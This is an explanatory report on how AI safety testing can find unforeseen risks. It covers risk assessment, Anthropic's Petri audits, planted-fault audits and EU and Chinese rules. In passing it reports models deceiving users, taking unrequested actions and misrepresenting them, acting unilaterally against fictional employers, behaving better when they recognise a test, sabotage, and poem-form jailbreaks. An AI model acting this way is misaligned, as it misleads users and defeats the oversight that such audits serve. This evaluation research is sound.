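Only seven of the 210 benchmarks in the matrix (about 3%) address risks that safety testers were unaware of. Only 72 include an explicit statement of their blind spots, so readers of the others must work out for themselves what a good score doesn't cover.

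The true share of open-ended testing is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed work that isn't labeled a benchmark. Stopping when no new patterns appear also produces a varied but possibly unrepresentative sample. Still, the imbalance seems too large for either problem to explain.

Yu and colleagues want testers to put more effort into open-ended methods, such as letting outsiders report failures and get credit for them. They also suggest grouping prompts by how they work instead of by their official label. In one study they cite, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into separate groups for practical planning and for role-play. A list of unsafe requests would have left out some harmless-looking prompts that drew harmful answers, but the grouping placed them with known unsafe ones.

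These methods work only after a failure has happened, at least in a test, whereas probabilistic risk assessment is meant to identify harms before anyone has encountered them.

### Tracing a harm before it happens

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment since the Apollo space programme. For a nuclear power plant, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for AI in April 2025. They chose to assess many possible harms roughly rather than a few precisely.

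Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that explains who can claim what but can't see or change anyone's records. The assessors start by describing the chatbot and its surroundings under four headings.

| Heading | What it covers | The benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Explains rules clearly and holds a natural conversation |
| Domain knowledge | What the system knows about | Benefits law and common reasons for refusing a claim |
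| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Open to claimants day and night, with no link to their records |
| Impact domains | Where harm could end up | Claimants' income and privacy, and public trust in the office |

The method's workbook divides these headings into narrower groups and gives example hazards for each. Wisakanto and colleagues say the examples are only illustrations and expect assessors to add hazards that suit the system. New hazards are therefore easy to add, though each one takes the time of someone who knows the field.

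For each item, the assessors imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. Suppose the chatbot becomes so good at conversation that claimants treat it like a member of staff. Some will tell it that they've started a part-time job and assume the office now knows, but the chatbot has no link to their records. The office keeps paying the old amount and months later demands the overpayment back.

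This step is the most likely to reveal a harm missing from a standard list. Testers wouldn't find it by looking for hazards such as hate, defamation and violent crime, and a judge could pass all the chatbot's replies. Jailbreaks wouldn't reveal it either, since the claimants are being honest.

The assessors also ask whether a harm comes from the system doing something well or badly. If the chatbot misstates an income limit, it has performed badly. The unreported job is harder to classify, because the chatbot converses well but can't pass anything on. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that people often overlook such mixtures of ability and weakness.

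A deeper assessment can examine every pair of items, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten items to 1,225 for fifty. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known or imagined threats instead of examining every combination.

### From a pathway to a risk level

Next, the assessors write out the chain of events, in which a claimant tells the chatbot about a job, believes the office knows, doesn't fill in the form and is overpaid. The assessors also consider how the harm could spread, for example through accrual, where many small harms add up to a large one as more people use the system.

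The assessors can also build the same chain backwards. They might start with a claimant who can't pay the rent, trace this to a repayment demand, then to an overpayment, then to an unreported change, and ask why the claimant didn't report it. This gives them a second chance to find any problem they missed while examining the chatbot's abilities.

Estimating the likelihood of the whole chain at once would be very hard, so the assessors estimate each link. Suppose 5% of users mention a relevant change to the chatbot, 10% of those believe they've reported it, and 40% of that group end up with an overpayment:

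0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002

With 200,000 users a year, about 400 people would end up in debt to the office.

The workbook then sorts estimates like this into six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood, from odds of at least one in ten to less than one in a trillion. The likelihood applies to the outcome as a whole during the assessment period. Several hundred overpayments in a year would therefore probably get the highest likelihood level, even though each user's risk is small. Their severity level would probably be near the bottom. A fixed table combines the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

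The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of items. A separate log records the assumptions and evidence behind every estimate, so another team can see where it disagrees.

### How far to trust the estimates

Small errors build up when assessors multiply several guesses. If each of the three percentages could be twice as high or half as high, the number of people affected could be from 50 to 3,200. This is a good reason to use broad bands instead of exact probabilities.

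Yu and colleagues faced similar uncertainty when they estimated the yearly cost of copyright claims for a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiplied the failure rate in a jailbreak test by the number of requests, the share that use jailbreaks, the chance of a lawsuit and the typical award. The result was about $10,000 a year, or a hundred times that if awards were near the top of the range. They had no reliable figure for how many jailbreaks involve copyright, so they used the share of requests that involve any jailbreak. Assessors can use court records to estimate copyright costs, but they may have nothing comparable for a new kind of harm.

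Another problem is that the rule for combining opinions tends to produce higher results for larger teams. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, and the team then records the highest remaining estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks. Suppose each assessor has an independent 10% chance of rating a scenario too high, even after discussion. A team of two will overrate it 19% of the time, and a team of eight 57% of the time. A buyer comparing two chatbots should therefore check that teams of similar size assessed them.

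The most serious limitation is that assessors can't estimate the risk of a harm they haven't thought of. A report card with low risk levels could mean that the chatbot is safe or that the assessors missed some harms.

Even so, the office can use rough numbers to decide what to check first. The 10% figure for people who believe they've reported a change is a guess, but staff could ask 100 claimants who mentioned a change to the chatbot whether they think the office knows about it. If 30 say yes, the estimate rises from 400 people to 1,200. The office could then have the chatbot explain that it can't update a claim, and add a test to check that it gives this explanation.

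There is still little evidence that the method finds more harms than others do. Experts from established fields of risk assessment reviewed it and particularly liked the division into steps and the option of working backwards from a harm. They also asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgment before they start. Their feedback suggests that the method makes sense to specialists, but it doesn't show that people who use it discover risks others miss. The workbook was an early version in initial user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe it as a foundation for future studies of how well it covers hazards and how consistently people apply it.

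Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also argue for looking beyond the model. They write that red teaming began in the military as a way to challenge assumptions, but AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in models they have already built. They want it to start when an organisation first proposes a system, with questions such as whether AI is needed and what new problems the system could create. At the benefits office, someone might have asked at that stage why the chatbot would take questions about claims but have no way to pass on a change. A better language model wouldn't solve that problem, and could make it worse by seeming more like a member of staff.

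### Petri: automated audits with human instructions

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which language models do most of the testing. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to create and often the behaviour to look for. Unlike a seed prompt, it's addressed to the model doing the testing and doesn't have to contain a harmful request.

That model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the system prompt. It can also invent tools for the system under test, such as an email account, and make up what they return. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

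A second model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 default dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. Researchers use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. They can extend Petri to new scenarios, some new interfaces and new standards of harm by adding seed instructions, tools and scoring dimensions, without rebuilding it.

Petri's main attraction is speed. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on how much models rely on their written reasoning. With Petri, they recreated it in about 15 minutes.

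In the first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. These models are now old, and Anthropic calls the trial a pilot rather than a definitive benchmark.

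Using several judges was a sensible precaution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own models. GPT-5, for example, gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did. Petri has since become more independent of Anthropic. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

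### Findings that needed a human reader

During the pilot, some models reported apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic had already seen this in earlier audits. The researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and identified four factors that might explain the behaviour. They then wrote scenarios to test each factor on several models.

The models may have been acting out a familiar story about a corporate scandal. To test this, the researchers removed the wrongdoing. In one scenario, a company was putting clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe but that the company wanted to keep it quiet. Models tried to report this less often than real wrongdoing, but some still did. This supports the idea that they were responding partly to the scenario's resemblance to a scandal story.

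A fixed test of whether models report crimes would probably have missed this pattern. Petri made it quick to investigate, but people noticed it and thought of removing the crime.

In another example, from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. Researchers who read the transcripts found that the model often did things nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. The judge scored unrequested action and deception separately, and the link between them became clear only when people read the conversations.

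### How the instructions and scores narrow the search

Petri's auditor can improvise, but people choose the scenario it starts from. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and much better at producing variations on a human idea. The auditor works best with specific instructions, but describing one failure more precisely makes the conversation less likely to reveal a different one.

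A few of the published instructions are much more open-ended. One has the auditor communicate only in arrows and try to make the other model misbehave, without specifying how. An unusual test like this could reveal something unexpected, but it provides little evidence of how the model will treat ordinary users.

For the benefits chatbot, a researcher could tell the auditor to play a claimant who mentions a new job. If nobody has thought of that problem, the auditor might never raise it. Even if it did, its simulated claimant would wrongly think the office had recorded the change only if the auditor wrote it that way. A real claimant might make that mistake on their own, so the office needs to talk to real claimants to discover this kind of misunderstanding.

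Nobody can read every conversation, so researchers use scores to choose which ones to read, and this narrows the search further. The pilot produced 7,770 conversations, which would take nearly 1,300 hours to read at ten minutes each. If researchers read only those with high scores, they'll miss harms that the judge doesn't recognise.

Petri partly deals with this through a broad score for misaligned behaviour, meant to cover anything concerning. SAIF's rating form has no similar box for other problems. Anthropic also includes scores such as "disappointing behavior" because, contrary to their instructions, judges sometimes marked a conversation as misaligned when they had no other way to flag it. The researchers informally observed that extra categories made the broad score more accurate.

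Average scores can hide rare failures. If a model behaves terribly on one of the 111 instructions and perfectly on the rest, its average is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers should look at the worst conversations as well as the average, and read a random sample in case the judge missed something. A random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of all conversations.

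The auditor's behavior also limits what Petri can find. Early versions asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal. Later versions improved but still didn't write like ordinary users. The auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as users in a large collection of real chats, "philosophical" 112 times as often and "consciousness" 107 times as often. It also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some of this may come from the instructions, which include a debate about the foundations of ethics. But a test in which the simulated users are mostly curious and philosophical could easily miss how a model treats someone who is tired, confused or in a hurry.

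Auditor models fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, confused its role with that of the model under test in about 10% of the conversations where it was the auditor. Using several auditors reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes but won't help much with flaws they share.

### When a test looks like a test

As with ESRRSim, a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Petri's early conversations contained many clues, such as messages dated 2024 that a newer model could tell were out of date. Anthropic said this complicated some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's results and probably made its scores for behaviours such as self-preservation look slightly too good.

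Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each step the auditor takes and requests a rewrite if the step seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the instructions, for example by adding background details and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. The researchers tested both changes on ten models.

For Claude models, the classifier alone reduced how often they mentioned being in a test by a median of 37.2%, the revised instructions alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. For instance, a model that had mentioned the test in 30 of 100 conversations would now do so in about 16. These figures include only suspicions that the models expressed, so some may have recognised the test without saying so.

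Greater realism made low scores harder to interpret, because a low score could mean that a model had declined to misbehave or that it hadn't noticed the opportunity. Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the revised tests, but when researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity because it appeared later, surrounded by routine material.

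Testers can separate these cases by recording whether the model noticed the opportunity. Suppose it notices the opportunity in 25 of 100 conversations and misbehaves in five of those. Its failure rate is 5% overall and 20% when it notices. Both figures are useful because the model may also overlook opportunities that real users give it. But at that rate, testers would need about 400 conversations to get 100 in which the model notices the opportunity.

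Some clues that a model is being audited can't be removed without changing the test. To check whether a model abuses unusual authority, auditors have to give it that authority, which alone may signal an audit.

Petri 2.0 also added 70 instructions, bringing the total to 181. The new ones cover topics such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. They expand the range of harms Petri can look for, but again people had to think of those harms first. Anthropic's researchers say that when they work on seed instructions, they spend most of their time brainstorming possible behaviours, including some that may matter only for more capable models.

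### How to measure what an audit misses

The number of problems an audit finds doesn't show how good the audit is, because an audit that finds ten may have missed one or a hundred. One solution is to hide known problems in a system and see how many the auditors find.

One team could plant 20 faults in the benefits chatbot and ask a second team to find them, without telling it how many there are or what kind. If the second team finds 16, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. Finding four of only five planted faults would give the same rate, but with an interval of roughly 28% to over 99%. The second team should also examine an unaltered chatbot to check for false alarms, since a team that reports everything as a fault would find all 20.

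*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 Anthropic study, used planted problems to test the company's own audits. It found that they can catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. This is a useful check, because an audit that can't find obvious sabotage is unlikely to find anything subtle. But sabotage is already a well-known concern, so success doesn't show that the same audit would discover a harm nobody had listed.

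To test for that, the people who plant the faults would have to choose ones that the auditors' instructions and scoring categories don't cover. Somebody would still have imagined each fault, so the test would only show how well auditors find problems that are new to them, which is probably as close as a planned experiment can get.

Auditors can also estimate how many problems remain without planting any. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two separate catches. Suppose one team finds 12 problems in the benefits chatbot, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

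12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different problems between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Two teams that both start with Petri's published instructions would probably find many of the same problems, which would make the estimate too low.

Another approach is to compare a dated list of risks with what later went wrong. Petri's published instructions suit this well because they have dated versions, with 111 entries in October 2025 and 181 in January 2026. Researchers could count how many of the following year's incidents each set covers to see whether the 70 additions helped.

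The sycophancy case shows why the choice of list matters. Research published before April 2025 described the problem, but OpenAI's release tests didn't cover it. Sycophancy would therefore count as foreseen when compared with the research but as missed when compared with the tests. Using both lists would show whether people had failed to imagine a risk or failed to test for it.

Such comparisons need strict rules, because a vague list can seem to predict almost anything. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues listed as risks safety measures that work in tests but fail in use, and harmful coordination between AI systems. A generous reader could treat either as a prediction of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though a stricter one would object that neither describes agents attacking an outside company during an evaluation. Researchers should therefore agree on what counts as a match before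 they look at the incidents, and the people judging matches should not know which list each entry came from.

They would also need reasonably complete records of what went wrong. Unlike dramatic failures that reach the news, quiet ones may never be linked to AI. The benefits office would probably record its overpayments as caused by claimants failing to report a change, and nobody would think to add them to a list of chatbot incidents.

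## Rules on updating tests and looking for unknown risks

A company has little commercial reason to look for harms that nobody has reported. The search costs money, and anything it finds may delay a release. Governments have begun to regulate this in quite different ways. The EU expects the makers of the most advanced models to look beyond its list of risks, while China sets a minimum number of test questions and a timetable for renewing them. In their own safety policies, developers promise almost nothing about unknown risks.

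### How the EU code goes beyond its own list

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to frontier capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can do this.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the code, but adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's text. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including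 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

Signatories whose models fall under the safety chapter have to assess four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. They also have to list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, such as discrimination and risks to public mental health. Signatories can gather ideas from research papers, incident databases and interviews with people the model affects. They also have to consider serious incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office.

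Reviewing the research literature is a good way to find unknown knowns, the risks that researchers understand but safety testers overlook. For example, a company that did this before April 2025 would have come across sycophancy, and public mental health would have been an obvious heading to list it under.

However, the company then has to decide which risks on its list are systemic, and sycophancy might not qualify. A systemic risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Yang and colleagues found sycophancy in small open models, so a company could argue that it doesn't meet this condition. Another company could argue that flattery becomes more dangerous as models become more persuasive and reach more people. The code calls for signatories to interpret such cases in good faith, so the company that would have to do the extra testing makes the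 first decision.

Many ordinary harms fall outside the chapter. It probably would not cover the benefits chatbot that left claimants in debt, because that harm came from how one office set up its service, not from a frontier capability.

### What the code means by open-ended testing

A signatory must evaluate the model for each systemic risk it identifies, and the evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Automated audits with a tool such as Petri would be one way to do such testing.

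In the code, this duty is part of analysing risks that the company has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve the understanding of those risks. A tester examining cyberattacks would therefore look for surprising behaviour related to cyberattacks. In the matrix of awareness and understanding, that is mostly a search for known unknowns.

An unexpected finding can still lead the company to add a risk to its list, because signatories have to consider relevant information about the model when they compile the list. If the cyberattack tester noticed that the model encouraged paranoid users, the company would have a reason to add that risk. But the code doesn't require anyone to test a model without a particular systemic risk in mind.

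It also does not set a minimum amount of open-ended testing. Its general standards for evaluations include qualified staff, adequate computing power and enough time, and it describes at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A company could meet all these standards while spending nearly the whole period on fixed tests.

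Signatories also have to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help officials see what a test looked like, but officials can't learn much about rare failures from five samples. If a behaviour appears in 2% of conversations, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of five samples will include it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to in order to check the company's interpretation of the results.

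Once a model is released, the code relies more on outsiders. Signatories have to monitor how their models behave in use, for example through user feedback, bug bounties or public forums. They also have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections may do more to uncover unlisted harms than the clause on open-ended testing, because outside evaluators have less reason to stop when they find something inconvenient.

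### When a company has to test again

Some of the code's deadlines for updates depend on the calendar. A signatory has to review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months and send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

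A company also has to revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier tests.

A new jailbreak could be such a finding. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it refuses requests about biological weapons, and researchers then show that it answers many of them when they are written as poems. The company would have to update its assessment, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". The code also expects testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, so they can't keep using last year's jailbreaks if attackers have newer ones.

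The code has a stricter rule for planned changes to a model. If a change calls for a new report, the company has to finish the full assessment before releasing it. This would have been relevant to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o if the code had applied then. But the rule takes effect only when a company has grounds to expect a material change, and OpenAI thought each part of the update looked beneficial. The code's lighter tests throughout a model's life are meant to close this gap, but they can do so only if they measure the behaviour that changed.

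None of these deadlines requires new test questions. A company could reuse old questions if they still met the code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluation, which means methods at the forefront of research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve AI safety meaningfully if companies adopt it widely. Its effect on the tests will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets phrases such as "state-of-the-art".

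### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include requesting documents, running its own evaluations and demanding corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

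The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's later *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies.

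By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Arab48 links the figure of 30 companies to safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests the figure refers to the copyright requests. Arab48 also notes that a request doesn't establish a breach.

The Commission has taken a harder tone in public. After several incidents involving AI agents, a spokesman told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). These facilities could matter a great deal for finding unknown risks, because officials would no longer have to rely on a company's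 account of its own search.

According to Mondaq, the safety requests focused on how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks and how they monitor use after release. Companies can document much of this work with security records and usage logs, but proving that they looked for unexpected risks is much harder.

### China's test question banks

China's rules are much easier to check. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. It requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month.

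The bank has to cover 31 risks in five groups. The first two groups, content that violates "core socialist values" and discrimination, contain 17 risks, and each risk needs at least 50 questions. The other 14 risks, which include commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services, need at least 20 each. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it chooses.

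To assess a service, people review its answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. At two minutes per answer, reviewing 1,000 takes about 33 hours.

The pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a service can pass even if it fails every question on particular risks. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions and a service fails every question on seven risks that have only 20 questions each. Those 140 questions make up 7% of the bank, so the service would still score about 93% if it answered the rest acceptably.

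The monthly updates don't add risks to the list, and neither do new jailbreaks in SAIF. The document specifies how often the bank has to change but not how much, so a provider could make only a trivial change each month.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on this document and took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't bind companies by itself. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, and they require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Because the standard describes how to do this assessment, a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a public chatbot approved. The figures here come from the 2024 document, so a provider preparing an assessment now should take its numbers, including the update interval, from the national standard.

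### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

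One criterion covers identifying unknown risks, mainly through open-ended red teaming. To score well, a company has to commit to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention this, and 10% means it barely mentions it.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, mention that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None describes a process for finding them. The companies did equally badly on a related criterion, which measures whether they use the results of red teaming to improve their models of how harm could occur.

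The table shows the companies' scores for the whole framework and for risk identification, along with whether they have signed the EU's safety chapter.

| Company | Whole framework | Risk identification | Signed the EU chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | Yes (Google) |
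| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Yes |

Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score and has three parts: covering known risks, modelling how harm could occur, and searching for unknown risks. A company can therefore lead the table while promising almost nothing about unknown risks, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

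Seven of the twelve companies have signed an EU chapter that requires open-ended testing, but their frameworks barely mention it. They may describe the work in other documents. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues didn't score. The signatories averaged 18% for risk identification and the other five companies averaged 15%, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few companies.

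The scores also cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but the scoring leaves that out because old research doesn't show that a company still does the work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may underrate companies that do more than they publish. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Neither problem casts much doubt on the result for unknown risks, where G42 did as badly as everyone else.

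It is too early to tell whether frameworks revised in 2026 do better. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February, after the assessment period closed, so Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version drops Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, but they don't score its provisions on unknown risks.

METR has already published better wording. Its outline based on the EU code (METR, 2025) includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, and its sample framework has a section on open-ended red teaming and how to use the findings. A company that adopted such a section and filled in the details would probably score well above 10%.

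A California law, SB-53, may give large developers a reason to leave their frameworks vague. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which should encourage them to keep their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a developer could clearly break a commitment to 500 hours of open-ended testing, but not a statement that it "may" look for emerging risks.

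### Counting questions and judging a search

An auditor can check a question bank without knowing much about AI, because the number of questions, the number for each risk and the date of the last update are easy to verify. With clear minimums, small companies also know what to do, and careless companies can't use the same test for years. The workload is predictable too. If a provider replaced 100 questions a month and each took half an hour to write and check, that would take about 50 hours a month.

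The obvious danger is that a supplier could follow the rules without improving its test. If the library required its chatbot supplier to write ten new questions a month, the supplier could take ten old ones and change the titles of the novels. The auditor would count ten new questions, but they would contain no new tricks and would still test only for spoilers. Requiring some questions to come from recent complaints or newly published attacks would make the test more useful, though the auditor would then have to judge whether each question was really new.

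Frequent changes also make results harder to compare from month to month, unless the provider keeps some old questions or releases numbered versions, as MLCommons does.

An open-ended search can find harms that no list contains, but nobody can say when it is finished. Suppose one company spends 1,000 hours looking for unexpected behaviour and finds eight problems, while another spends 50 hours and finds none. The second company's report looks better, although its model may be worse. The second company also avoids extra work, because the EU code requires separate scenarios, evaluations and mitigations for each newly identified systemic risk. If a regulator counts every discovery against the company that made it, companies will soon report fewer discoveries.

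Requiring a minimum number of hours would only partly help. Testers could work for 1,000 hours on familiar jailbreaks, and their detailed report would look much like one from a serious search for unknown risks.

It is easier to check who is responsible for the search. The code expects systemic risk to be monitored by an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret this part of the code and includes a detailed checklist. Having a named person with a budget and some independence doesn't prove that the search is good, but without one there's a fair chance that nobody will follow up on a tester's doubts, as happened with GPT-4o.

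Auditors could also ask for a log of every surprising result and what the company did about it. A log would be suspicious if it had no entries after a year of testing, or if no surprise had ever led to a new test. Companies could invent minor surprises to fill the log, but auditors can compare it with a random sample of the original conversations.

The strongest check would be for an outside body to plant faults in a copy of the model and see whether the company finds them. This would measure how well the company searches rather than how much effort it makes. It would be expensive, and the faults would have to change each time. That burden seems reasonable for the few companies under the EU's safety chapter, but not for a small supplier of library chatbots. It would be more realistic for a small supplier to add new test questions regularly and give users an easy way to report problems.

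Regulators would need skilled staff to run such checks. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the code to be reviewed regularly, for example every two years. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier and assess how they affected its work. The AI Office has since gained the support of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They could help it judge a company's search if it asks them to examine the tests as well as the company's reports.
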